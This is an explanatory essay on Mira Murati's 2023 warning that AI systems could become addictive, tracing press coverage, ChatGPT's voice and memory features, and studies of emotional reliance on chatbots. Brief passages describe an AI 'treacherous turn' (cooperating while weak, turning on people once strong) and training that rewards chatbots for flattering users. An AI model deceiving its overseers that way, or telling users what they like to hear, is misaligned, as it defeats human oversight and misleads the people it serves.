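# Mira Murati's 2023 warning that AI systems could become addictive

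## What did Murati say, and what did she mean?

In September 2023 Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer of OpenAI, warned an audience in Washington, D.C., that developers could design AI systems "in the wrong way", that the systems could become "extremely addictive", and that people could "sort of become enslaved to them". Murati ran OpenAI's work on ChatGPT, the chatbot that had brought AI to a mass public less than a year earlier. She was talking about what such products might do to their users, and she tied that danger to how developers chose to build them.

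*Who is Mira Murati?*, a Fortune interview by Robison and Lev-Ram (2023), traces her route from Albania to Tesla, where she was a product manager on the Model X, and then to OpenAI, which she joined in 2018 when it was a research lab of 40 or 50 people. She became chief technology officer in May 2022, according to Fast Company Middle East. By April 2023 she led the research, product and safety teams, according to SecurityWeek's *Insider Q&A*, an Associated Press interview, so she was responsible for what ChatGPT could do, how it reached the public and how safe it was. She announced her departure on 25 September 2024 (Fortune, 2024), almost exactly a year after the warning. Most of the trouble over chatbots and attachment came after that, when other people were in charge.

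OpenAI had planned ChatGPT as a research demonstration. It released the chatbot in November 2022 and had a million users within five days. Murati's forecast was too low by a factor of ten or more, according to a Financial Times interview that Today in the Markets reposted. Two months after launch, ChatGPT had more than 100 million monthly users. By the autumn of 2023, consumer growth had slowed but business use was growing rapidly. Robison and Lev-Ram reported that OpenAI was on course for more than $1 billion in revenue that year, up from just under $30 million in 2022. For nearly all of this time, people used ChatGPT by typing, and spoken conversation was only just becoming available. Murati's warning was therefore largely about products that did not exist yet, though OpenAI was among the companies most likely to build them.

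Addiction, in the strict sense, is use that a person cannot control and continues despite harm. Heavy use alone doesn't qualify, since a programmer who consults ChatGPT two hundred times a day may simply find it useful. Emotional reliance, OpenAI's later term, means depending on a chatbot for comfort or company so much that it may displace other people or harm the user's wellbeing. According to The Star's *OpenAI worries its AI voice may charm users* (2024), the company was concerned by August 2024 that a realistic voice might lead people to bond with the bot and have less contact with other people. It linked this to anthropomorphization, which means attributing human feelings, intentions or character to a machine. A person can have an addiction without emotional reliance, or the reverse. Someone who relies on a chatbot for comfort every evening may still be able to stop, while someone who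 can't stop may feel no fondness for it, as with slot machines.

### The remark and its argument

The Atlantic Festival took place on 28 and 29 September 2023 at The Wharf, in Washington. The Atlantic (2023) had announced eight weeks earlier that Murati would be interviewed on its Ideas Stage. The wording of her remark comes from press reports. Blaze Media's *AI could become 'extremely addictive' and 'enslave' people* quotes her at the greatest length, but Blaze took the central sentence from the Epoch Times. Neither Blaze nor CryptoPolitan's *Open AI Executive Highlights Risks of AI Addiction and Human Subjugation* (2023), published on 1 October, names the interviewer, the day or the question she was answering.

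Because the question is missing, it is unclear which capability Murati meant when she said that with "this enhanced capability" comes "the other side". CryptoPolitan's writer took her to mean the ability of AI systems to understand users' preferences and interests. This reading is plausible and fits what she said next, since a product that learns what a person likes can also learn what keeps the person coming back. But the evidence for it is thin. The article paraphrases her festival remarks in overheated prose instead of quoting them, and Blaze makes no such link. She may have meant something more general, such as systems getting better at most things.

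The argument works on either reading. Put in order, with the joints filled in, it goes roughly like this:

1. More capable AI systems bring more benefit, and the same capability can also do harm.
2. Whether it does harm depends partly on design, and developers may get the design wrong.
3. A badly designed system could draw people into compulsive use, to the point where they are "sort of" enslaved to it.
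4. Developers can't tell in advance how people will respond. "We really don't know out of the box", Murati said; they have to discover, learn and explore.
5. They should therefore keep weighing how much value the technology provides "in the real world" against how far they have reduced its risks.

Her argument depends mostly on the third step, which she explained in the least detail. In the published quotations, she gives no example of a wrong design. She comes closest when she describes systems built "in a way that really doesn't enhance our lives".

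One obvious candidate is a product designed to maximise the time people spend on it. But a company can end up with something similar unintentionally because of how developers train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model typically learns to predict those ratings, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers that would score well. These ratings reflect what people like when they read an answer, but not how a year of such answers affects them. If people reliably prefer to hear that they are right or interesting, training can strengthen a chatbot's tendency to tell them so.

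Murati presented the method as a safeguard. In a separate interview that Blaze Media quoted, she said its purpose was to align the system with human values, so that it would be "more likely to do the right thing". The worry about ratings is an inference from how the method works, and those quotations don't show that she shared it. But the method she relied on to prevent bad behaviour could, in principle, produce the kind of product she was warning about.

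Murati spoke of "a significant risk" in developing the systems wrong, but she put no number on it. The phrase could mean that developers have a sizeable chance of getting the design wrong, or that the consequences would be serious if they did. Her warning is also conditional, which makes it harder to test. Confirming it would require evidence that people use these systems in ways they can't control and that harm them, and that developers' choices are the cause. Hours of daily use wouldn't be enough, though evidence of emotional reliance would support a weaker version of the warning. The warning could still be right even if most people use a chatbot without trouble.

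### From "sort of" to "subjugation"

Blaze's headline kept "could" but dropped Murati's other hedges and made AI the one that might "enslave" people. She had said that we might become enslaved *to* the systems, as people can be to a habit or a phone, which doesn't require anyone to do the enslaving. The article restored a little of her meaning with the words "in a sense", but it attributed the danger to improper programming, which implies a bug. Murati's word was "design", and a product can work exactly as designed and still be bad for the people who use it.

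CryptoPolitan's headline used the phrase "Human Subjugation", and its article ended with the hope that technology would remain a servant and not a master. In December, an opinion piece in Cyber Defense Magazine, Mattapalli and Kalahasty's (2023) *Open AI Exec Warns AI is “Extremely Addictive,” Humanity Could Become “Enslaved”*, drifted further from Murati's claim. Its headline presented addictiveness as a present fact about AI in general. They opened with Frankenstein's monster and the idea of a technology that turns on its creators, and cited Murati as evidence that such fears "may not be far off". They also wrote of the "misapplication" of AI, which shifts attention from the people who design a system to the people who apply it. To their credit, they later quoted her as speaking of a possibility, and of "users" becoming enslaved rather than humanity.

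Blaze and CryptoPolitan both added a comparison with social media in their own words. Murati may well have made it on stage, but neither outlet quotes her doing so, so it is safer not to credit her with the claim that AI would be *more* addictive than social media.

Still, Murati chose the word "enslaved" herself, and an executive who uses it in front of journalists can't be very surprised by the headlines.

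### Dependence is not takeover

Murati went straight from "addictive" to "enslaved" in one sentence, so the second word most naturally reads as intensifying the first. Her follow-up supports this reading, because she talked about whether the technology would enhance people's lives and about trading its value against its risks, as one would with a consumer product. That would be a strange way to discuss machines seizing power, since few people would accept that in exchange for a more useful assistant.

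Murati discussed catastrophe separately, in the interview with Robison and Lev-Ram that Fortune published on 5 October, the week after the festival. She distinguished "normal" misuse from a "treacherous turn", a phrase that usually refers to an AI system that cooperates while it is weak and acts against people once it is strong enough to succeed. She thought nuclear weapons were the closest comparison for the effect of such technology on international politics. Asked about the utopian and apocalyptic camps, she said both outcomes were possible and called herself "very optimistic", then added that there was "some small chance" of what she described as basically the end of civilisation. She pointed to a dedicated OpenAI team, with a great deal of computing power, working on how to keep AI systems acting in accordance with human values.

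A treacherous turn and an addictive chatbot do harm through mechanisms that have little in common. A treacherous turn requires a system with aims of its own, the ability to pursue them against resistance, and some reason to hide them in the meantime. An addictive chatbot needs none of these. It can be fairly weak and do just what its user asks, and still do harm because the user keeps asking. The remedies differ as well. Research on the hidden aims of powerful systems won't reveal that somebody has stopped seeing friends, and a limit on late-night use won't restrain a system that is trying to escape control. Reading "enslaved" as a forecast of machine rule therefore misrepresents both of Murati's positions. It makes her festival remark far more dramatic than it was and obscures the "small chance" she gave to catastrophe.

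### An executive warning about her own product

Murati was warning about something she managed, which could make her warning seem more credible or more suspect. Mattapalli and Kalahasty thought it made her comment significant, presumably because an insider knows more and has less reason to criticise the product. Fortune (2023) had already reported a sceptical view of such warnings in May 2023, when AI leaders compared the danger of AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Critics complained that chief executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman talked about existential risk to distract from harms their products were already causing. When Murati called for AI regulation that February, Mollman (2023), in *ChatGPT must be regulated and A.I. ‘can be used by bad actors,’* remarked that executives don't normally encourage more regulation.

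The charge of distraction doesn't fit the festival remark well, because addiction would harm customers through ordinary use of a consumer product, and raising it draws attention to that product. A better complaint is about responsibility. Murati said that "we" might design the systems in the wrong way, and she was prominent among the people designing them. If she thought the danger was significant, one might ask why she was describing it to a festival audience when she could have been preventing it in her own work.

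Judging by her other interviews that year, Murati would reply that nobody can rule out addiction through in-house testing. Fast Company Middle East said she led OpenAI's strategy of testing its tools in public, and in the interview that Today in the Markets reposted, she called ChatGPT's "contact with reality" incredibly important for working out what to prioritise, though she was talking about the turn to building products at least as much as about safety. She told Robison and Lev-Ram that staff scrutinise the training data before a prototype exists, then test the prototype internally and bring in red-teamers, experts who look for vulnerabilities in the areas that worry the company. They add safeguards, then audit the output again to check that the fixes haven't made the product useless. OpenAI starts out strict and becomes more permissive as it learns. This approach is reasonable if developers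 really can't know "out of the box" how people will respond, because keeping a chatbot in the lab teaches them little about dependence, and mistakes probably do less harm while the systems are weak.

But her examples were all problems that testers can find quickly: photorealistic faces, harmful bias, and prompts that a model should or shouldn't refuse. Dependence doesn't show up in any single output, since each reply may be warm and helpful and pass inspection. To detect it, a company has to follow users over weeks or months and ask about their lives offline. If it loosens restrictions with experience but without doing this, it will tend to assume that slow harms aren't happening because it hasn't seen them.

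Commercial pressure makes this worse, as Murati partly acknowledged. She told Robison and Lev-Ram that the downside of competition was "a race to the bottom on safety", which every company had to resist, and that OpenAI had the right incentives to do so. She was less sure that the company could predict new capabilities and get ahead of the risks of deployment, and she said that precautions "can't just be policies and ideas". But she also welcomed competition because it helps people get "products that they love", which daily usage figures can't easily distinguish from products that people find hard to stop using.

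So the defence of gradual release holds only if somebody learns from it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that a new voice feature prompted OpenAI's first study of how its chatbot affected users. That feature came in May 2024, more than seven months after Murati told her audience that developers had to find out about such effects. OpenAI was responsible for the delay, but Murati's job title alone doesn't make her personally responsible for it.

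## How did ChatGPT become more like a person to talk to?

On 25 September 2023, three days before the Atlantic Festival opened, OpenAI announced that people would be able to talk to ChatGPT out loud. Paying subscribers and business customers got the feature on their phones over the next two weeks. They had to turn it on in the settings, and could choose from five voices that OpenAI had made with professional actors. OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023) suggests everyday uses at home, such as asking for a family bedtime story or settling a dinner-table debate. Murati demonstrated the feature to Robison and Lev-Ram for their Fortune interview. The talking ChatGPT and her warning about addictive systems reached the public within about ten days of each other.

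In the announcement's passage on risk, OpenAI said it was worried that criminals would use synthetic voices to impersonate public figures or commit fraud, and gave this as its reason for restricting the technology to voice chat. It also told users not to rely on ChatGPT in specialised fields without checking. It didn't mention that somebody might grow too fond of the voice, though the 2023 version was a rather poor conversational partner because of how OpenAI had built it.

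### From three models to one

ChatGPT's first voice feature used three models in sequence. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, turned the user's words into text, the ordinary ChatGPT model wrote a reply, and a third model read the reply aloud. Each step added a delay, and information was lost between them. Someone can say "I'm fine" cheerfully or through tears, but the transcript is the same, so the ChatGPT model couldn't tell the difference. The speech model then had to infer the tone of the reply from the text alone.

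In early 2024 OpenAI added memory to ChatGPT. Until then, each new chat had started without any information from earlier ones, so a user who wanted ChatGPT to take account of a divorce or a nut allergy had to mention it again. With memory, software saves short notes about the user and supplies them to the model along with later messages. The underlying model doesn't change, but the notes are enough to make a new chat feel like the continuation of an old one.

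GPT-4o followed in May 2024, and Murati presented it at the launch event. It handles text, images and sound in one neural network, so it can reply to speech without first converting it to text. According to the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's report on the model's risks and safety tests, it can respond to sound in as little as 232 milliseconds and takes 320 on average, about as long as people take to answer each other. It can also respond to how a person sounds and adjust its own delivery to suit.

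GPT-4o generates sound directly, so it can produce sounds that nobody intended. In rare cases during testing, it imitated the voice of the person talking to it. In one recording, it shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice like the tester's. OpenAI responded by training the model on a small set of approved voices and adding a separate program that cuts off the output if the voice strays from them.

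The public got GPT-4o's text features before its speech. Outside testers worked on successive versions from early March to late June, so testing of its speech continued for more than a month after the launch. By August, Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's feature for spoken conversation in near real time, was in a limited trial.

### Altman's misgivings and Johansson's objection

In October 2023, Altman and Murati appeared together at a Wall Street Journal event, where Altman said he had "deep misgivings" about a future in which people are closer to AI friends than to human ones. He accepted that other people would want such friends and that somebody would build them. He was happy for a chatbot to have a personality, as long as users knew they weren't talking to a person.

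Seven months later, on the day of the GPT-4o launch, Altman posted the word "her" on social media. Most people took it as a reference to *Her*, the 2013 film in which a lonely man falls in love with an operating system voiced by Scarlett Johansson. Johansson then said that Altman had asked her to voice ChatGPT, that she had refused, and that one of its voices, called Sky, sounded very much like her. OpenAI replied that Sky's voice was a different actress's, but withdrew it.

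The dispute over Sky was mostly about consent and likeness, which have little to do with dependence, since a user can grow attached to a voice that resembles nobody famous. But Sky had been one of the five voices since September 2023 without causing nearly as much controversy. Altman's post and Johansson's fame explain some of the difference. The rest may be due to the voice's newly quick, playful and expressive speech, which made it much easier to compare with the film.

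Altman's choice of film also fits poorly with his misgivings. *Her* is a love story, and not an especially cautionary one, about the closeness he had said he didn't want. Altman wrote the post, not Murati. Her documented connection is to the product, which she oversaw and introduced.

### How each feature could deepen attachment

OpenAI had ordinary reasons for all these changes. Speech helps people who can't easily type or read a screen, and faster replies mean less waiting. Each change could also strengthen users' attachment to ChatGPT, but in 2024 these were hypotheses with very little supporting data.

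Speed and tone probably work together to make ChatGPT seem like a person. A reply that comes as fast as a friend's avoids the long pause that reminds the user a machine is processing something. If the reply also softens when the user sounds upset, the user may hear concern in it. Besides anthropomorphization, OpenAI worried that a convincing human voice might lead people to trust the model's mistakes. It had also decided to block erotic and violent speech, partly because such material may be more evocative aloud than in writing. But a voice could also make ChatGPT seem less human if it gets the emotion slightly wrong. Text leaves more room to imagine someone on the other end, and people have fallen in love through letters.

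OpenAI described its models as deferential because users can interrupt them at any moment, which would be rude between people. It suggested that long exposure to this might influence social norms. The more specific worry that users will start interrupting their friends seems fairly weak to me, since people already speak differently to employers, dogs and satnavs without much confusion.

 A likelier effect is that people come to seem like hard work by comparison, since a friend expects a turn.

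OpenAI linked memory to the problem more directly than any other feature. It wrote that a model which stores key details and uses them in conversation creates "both a compelling product experience and the potential for over-reliance and dependence". Users may feel known, which is pleasant and hard to find elsewhere. They may also be reluctant to leave, even if they feel no affection for the system, because they would have to tell a replacement their whole story again. Memory could also help a system judge when to suggest phoning a friend, for example after a month of nightly conversations, if its developers want it to do so.

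ChatGPT has been available at any hour since its release, before it had the other features. Friends go to sleep or get bored, so a person in distress has to stop for the night or spread the burden over several people. With a chatbot, they don't have to do either. GPT-4o also cost developers half as much to use as its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, which made long conversations cheaper to offer. But availability can't produce attachment by itself, or people would be attached to search engines. It more likely strengthens the effects of the other features.

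These changes reached users within about a year, while the audience was growing and the style of ChatGPT's written answers was changing. A later rise in attachment would therefore not show that the voice caused it. Separating the causes takes an experiment, such as the trial comparing voice with text that OpenAI later helped to run. Each of these features makes the product better for most users, so a developer would find it hard to leave one out, and none is plainly the "wrong" design that Murati had in mind at the festival.

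### What OpenAI observed before release

The system card came out on 8 August 2024, about seven weeks before Murati announced her departure. In a short passage on emotional reliance, OpenAI wrote that during early testing it had noticed people using language that might indicate a bond with the model, and it gave one example: "This is our last day together." The company thought these cases looked benign, but wanted to know how such effects would develop over longer periods and among more varied users.

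A tester whose access was about to end might have said this out of sadness, as a joke, or to see how the model would respond to sentiment. OpenAI's outside testers were covering "anthropomorphism risks" among many other subjects, so some of them had a professional reason to talk this way. The company did not report how many people used such language, how they compared with people who typed, or how anyone's wellbeing changed. Its observations establish that some people addressed GPT-4o as one might address a companion, but leave open how common this was, whether the voice caused it, and whether it did any harm.

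Effects that develop slowly would have been hard to see in these tests anyway. More than 100 outside testers took part, speaking 45 languages between them, but the first of the four phases used only single exchanges, and only the last had testers use the real phone app, with live conversation.

OpenAI also considered what might happen outside the laboratory. If users came to need less human company, that could benefit lonely people but could also damage healthy relationships. The benefit and the harm are difficult to separate because they come from the same mechanism. Loneliness is unpleasant, but it is also part of what prompts people to call someone. A chatbot that relieves it might give a shy person the confidence to go out, or might make staying in tolerable enough to continue for years. OpenAI didn't say which it expected, and in August 2024 it had no data from which it could tell.

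OpenAI had the means to collect evidence on attachment. For the same system card, it surveyed more than 3,800 people to study whether GPT-4o's voice could change political opinions. Conversations with the model shifted opinion 65% as much as conversations with a person did, and when participants were asked again a week later, the effect was down to 0.8%. An experiment on attachment would have needed more time and more delicate questions, but it could have used the same basic method of recruiting volunteers, including a comparison group and following up later.

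Persuasion got this treatment because it was one of four dangers in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its procedure for tracking catastrophic risks. The others were cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously. OpenAI could not release a model that scored "high" on any of them after safeguards. Emotional reliance had no score or threshold, so no amount of it would have delayed the launch under that procedure. Leaving it off a list of catastrophes is defensible, but as a result the risk closest to Murati's festival warning got only a few paragraphs. OpenAI said it intended to study emotional reliance further, including how closer integration of audio with the model's other features might affect people's behaviour.

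### Murati's interaction models

After leaving OpenAI, Murati co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, which had $2 billion in venture funding by May 2026, according to Semafor. That month, the company previewed its own approach to spoken AI, which it calls interaction models and which is meant to make talking with a machine more like talking with a colleague.

GPT-4o had merged three models into one, but most commercial speech systems still take turns. A separate, much simpler component detects when the user has stopped speaking and then starts the main model, which takes in nothing new while it answers. Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* describes a system that doesn't take turns. Every 200 milliseconds, it processes the latest sound and video and generates the next bit of output, which may be silence. It can therefore translate while someone is still speaking, or interrupt when it has something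 to add. A second, slower model works in the background on questions that need more thought. On one test of turn-taking, the company measured a delay of 0.40 seconds for its system, 0.57 for the quickest version of Google's Gemini that it tried, and 1.18 for the quicker setting of OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.0.

If a natural rhythm strengthens attachment, these models should strengthen it further. But they also depart from the deference that OpenAI had described in 2024. In one of the company's examples, a user asks the model to interrupt "when I say something wrong". Interrupting in this way makes a companion more human and less servile, and it isn't obvious which change matters more for dependence.

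The company presents the models as tools for work. In WIRED's *Mira Murati Wants Her AI to ‘Keep Humans in the Loop’*, Murati contrasts them with systems that complete long tasks alone and leave people with little to do. Her colleague Alexander Kirillov told the magazine that the model is "constantly there to be able to reply", meaning that it keeps perceiving throughout a session, but the phrase could equally describe a companion app. Murati said the work was heading towards AI that understands and predicts what people intend, and amplifies their preferences. CryptoPolitan had interpreted her 2023 warning as being about roughly that ability. If so, she is now building the capability whose "other side" she warned about, which is consistent with her view that the danger lies in the design.

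In July 2026, OpenAI released voice models that let users interrupt naturally and pause without being cut off. Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) describes them as a step towards making speech the main way people use AI.

Thinking Machines has said little about dependence. The safety work it reported for the interaction models dealt with refusing harmful requests in natural-sounding speech and keeping those refusals firm over long conversations. It listed long sessions as a limitation because of the amount of audio and video the system has to keep track of. Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human* (2026), an essay on the company's mission, argues for AI that leaves its users stronger in the long run, but doesn't discuss emotional dependence. It also says that the right interface "invites and rewards" human participation, which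 is a sensible aim for a work tool but would equally suit an addictive product such as a slot machine.

Murati returned to public speaking in June 2026 after 18 months away and argued that AI has too few structural checks, according to *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026). In that conversation with Bloomberg's Emily Chang, *Thinking Machines' Murati on AI's Next Chapter* (2026), she said people should have the information to "weigh for themselves what works for them". This has some appeal as an answer to who decides whether AI is safe, which was the question she was discussing, but it would be a weak safeguard for a user who can't stop. None of Chang's twelve questions concerned dependence, and Murati didn't raise it with WIRED either. Her silence in those interviews doesn't indicate whether she has changed her mind.

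According to its *Inkling Model Card*, Thinking Machines tested another of its models, Inkling, which handles text, audio and images, for "parasocial dependency", meaning one-sided attachment of the kind fans form with celebrities. Outside testers held open-ended conversations with the model to find problems that appear only after many exchanges. This testing comes closer to Murati's 2023 concern than anything the company reported in its preview of the interaction models.

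## What does the evidence show about reliance on chatbots?

Researchers studying dependence on chatbots mostly look for loss of control, distress when access ends, and neglect of other people or activities. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, used two questionnaires, both scored from 1 to 5. The emotional dependence questionnaire covers distress at separation from the chatbot and the feeling of needing it. The problematic use questionnaire covers excessive, compulsive use that harms a person's health or social life, which comes close to addiction in the strict sense. A high score isn't a diagnosis, because participants rate themselves and no clinician examines them.

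Hours of use are a poor substitute for these signs. Fang and colleagues cite a finding that heavily involved online gamers had better social and psychological outcomes than lonely people who played casually.

### The trial of 981 ChatGPT users

Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published their month-long randomised trial in March 2025. They recruited 2,539 people, according to a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). The 981 who finished received $100 each.

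Participants talked to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use ChatGPT in text, Advanced Voice Mode with a neutral, professional manner, or Advanced Voice Mode with a more expressive and responsive one. They also randomly assigned what people talked about. Some could discuss anything, some got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and some got an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

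The main analysis compared end-of-month scores, adjusting for starting scores, age, gender and time spent with ChatGPT. The last column gives the difference associated with spending one standard deviation more time per day on ChatGPT, which made someone a fairly heavy user by the trial's standards.

| Outcome and scale | Neutral voice compared with text | Engaging voice compared with text | One standard deviation more daily use |
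|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people (0–5) | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | +0.11 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

All these differences are tiny, and the scores were low to begin with. After the first week, participants averaged 1.45 for emotional dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, where 1 is the lowest possible score. They used ChatGPT for 5.32 minutes a day on average, barely more than the researchers required, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for four hours a night.

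The type of conversation had small, mixed effects. People given personal topics scored 0.03 points higher on loneliness than those who chose their own, but 0.06 lower on emotional dependence and 0.03 lower on problematic use. Among heavy users, dependence was higher with impersonal topics. Fang and colleagues suggest that these people may have come to rely on ChatGPT more for decisions and problem-solving than for comfort, though they didn't test this.

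Across the whole trial, people became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. But everyone in it used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show whether ChatGPT, the holidays or the time of year caused these changes.

### Did the voice make a difference?

Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in The New York Times that voice mode made no difference. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* reported that it helped reduce loneliness and emotional dependence, with diminishing returns for heavier users. Both accounts have some basis in the trial, because Fang and colleagues analysed the data in more than one way.

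The main analysis slightly favours voice, as the table shows. A second analysis followed participants week by week and allowed for similarity among each person's answers. Its estimates of the voice effects were mostly smaller, between 0.01 and 0.05 points, and none was statistically significant.

The weekly analysis is probably more reliable. The main analysis lists 981 people but reports 4,896 degrees of freedom, which should be slightly fewer than the number of independent observations. This suggests that it counted each person about five times, which would make the results look more precise than they are. If the margins of error should be √5 (about 2.2) times as wide, most of the voice effects would no longer be significant. The engaging voice's effect on emotional dependence would still be significant, as would its effect on problematic use, though only barely. The link between heavy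 use and worse scores would still be significant for all four outcomes, and it also appears in the weekly analysis.

OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary written jointly with the MIT Media Lab, is also too broad in claiming that the benefits of voice modes in general shrink with heavy use. In the trial's figures, the engaging voice's effects hardly changed with usage. But heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than heavy users of text, and one standard deviation of extra use cancelled the neutral voice's small advantage on problematic use.

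The trial gives no good evidence that a humanlike voice makes people more dependent, and weak evidence that an engaging voice makes them slightly less dependent. But people used the engaging voice for 6.16 minutes a day and text for 4.35, and both analyses adjust for time spent, so they would miss any harm an engaging voice causes by keeping people talking longer. The versions also differed in what they said, so the trial is partly a comparison of personalities. By the researchers' automated count, 47% of the text version's messages were empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one.

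### How common is it?

For the companion study, Phang and colleagues used a language model to check more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for signs of affective use, such as seeking support or expressing affection. No human read the conversations. The researchers compared a random sample of Advanced Voice Mode users with heavy users, defined as the top 1,000 by number of messages on any given day.

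The researchers looked closely at about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mainly English. Most of the signs were rare or absent in most of these people. In the top tenth, the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of conversations. Over the three months of the study, most people's affective use stayed level or fell, while a small group's rose.

The researchers also surveyed users in November 2024 and received 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from heavy users. Only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend or found it more comfortable than talking face to face, and heavy users were slightly more likely to do so. People who called it a friend tended to have more emotional conversations, though the researchers could compare answers with conversations for only about 400 people. The respondents may not be typical, because the survey was an optional pop-up on ChatGPT's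 website and Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published in October, estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. OpenAI was looking for people who might be attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Altman said that month that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). At that size, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week, a figure Platformer also calculated.

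The 1.2 million estimate could be far too high or too low. OpenAI accepts some false positives so that it misses fewer real cases, and wrongly flagging just one ordinary user in a thousand would produce 800,000 false cases every week. But OpenAI can only detect attachment that shows in what people write or say to ChatGPT, and many people don't mention that they have stopped seeing their friends. OpenAI also warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved, so a later rise or fall might not reflect any change in users.

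Using AI for company is far more common than what OpenAI measured, but it is also a much looser category. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. It covered AI in general, not ChatGPT, and found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those with an AI companion must have had human friends too. In most countries, young people were more likely to rate the quality of their AI companionship as medium than as high or low, which doesn't seem much like enslavement.

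### Does heavy use cause the harm?

In the ChatGPT trial, the researchers assigned the voice and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk. Heavy users may therefore have differed from light users in ways that affected their scores. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more and also felt lonelier, and adjusting for loneliness at the start wouldn't correct for this. The evidence on heavy users is also limited, since the top tenth of 981 people is only about 98. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed.

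Jason Phang, one of the OpenAI researchers, told Platformer that the findings were "correlations from a preliminary study". Platformer took them to suggest that lonely people are more likely to seek emotional bonds with bots. That is plausible, but a correlation can't show whether loneliness leads people to bond with bots or bonding with bots makes people lonelier.

In a preliminary set of about 400,000 real conversations from OpenAI's data, Phang and colleagues found most signs of affective use three to ten times as often in speech as in text. But when the trial assigned people to voice or text at random, the text conversations were more emotional. People who already want to talk about their feelings probably tend to choose voice, so the first comparison is not good evidence that speaking makes people emotional.

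The Gallup survey has the same weakness. Young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but according to Gault, the researchers said they couldn't tell whether loneliness had led people to AI, AI had affected their social lives, or something else explained both. *Do AI companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), an article on an app company's website, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which more use of social chatbots predicted later loneliness, and lonelier people also turned to chatbots more.

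*Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a study of users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Those who kept using it for companionship tended to have lower wellbeing about a year later, apparently because they had less contact with people. OpenAI had worried about this displacement. But only 439 of the original 1,182 participants completed the second survey. The researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts, which required assumptions about why people left. They also didn't assign anyone to use the app.

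The best evidence that ChatGPT itself affects people's social lives comes from an experiment by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who stopped for one day (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI.

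Few of these people used ChatGPT as a friend, and 84% gave productivity as their most frequent use. Without it, some asked other people for help with tasks they would have given to AI. A chatbot can evidently reduce human contact without anyone becoming attached to it, because a person no longer needs to ask a colleague how to fix a spreadsheet. Losing that contact matters, but it isn't emotional reliance, and a test for attachment would not detect it. The result also needs to be replicated, because participants knew which group they were in and the effect on loneliness was small.

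### What happens when AI seeks a relationship?

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbot design more directly than the ChatGPT trial had. The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model much smaller than the best commercial systems. They made it warmer or colder by measured amounts by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in its internal activity. The warmest versions joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in building a relationship, while the coldest were formal and did none of these things.

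In the main trial, 2,028 British adults were to talk to one of five versions of a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. But people who talked to the relationship-seeking versions felt about 6 points sadder on average when their conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They were also more interested in seeking AI companionship in future.

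The warmer versions neither improved nor measurably damaged people's emotional or social health. They lifted mood during conversations, but this benefit faded over the month.

These results support the suspicion that developers can accidentally produce a chatbot that people become too attached to, because relationship-seeking behaviour is rated in single conversations, when it is most appealing. Attachment peaked at half the maximum warmth, while the warmest version put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was already at a little over a quarter of the maximum by the researchers' measure. Giving the model access to earlier chats made little difference, even though participants noticed it, so memory may matter less than OpenAI had feared, at least over a month.

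Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking for the AI and their distress at separation had risen or fallen. They classed the 23% whose liking fell while their distress rose as showing signs of dependency. That figure includes people who talked to relationship-avoiding versions of the AI as well as relationship-seeking ones. The sorting also had no category for people who had hardly changed, so some of them will have landed in the dependency group by chance. The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern. When the conversations were also about emotional subjects, there was one more for every 11.

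### Is "addiction" the right word?

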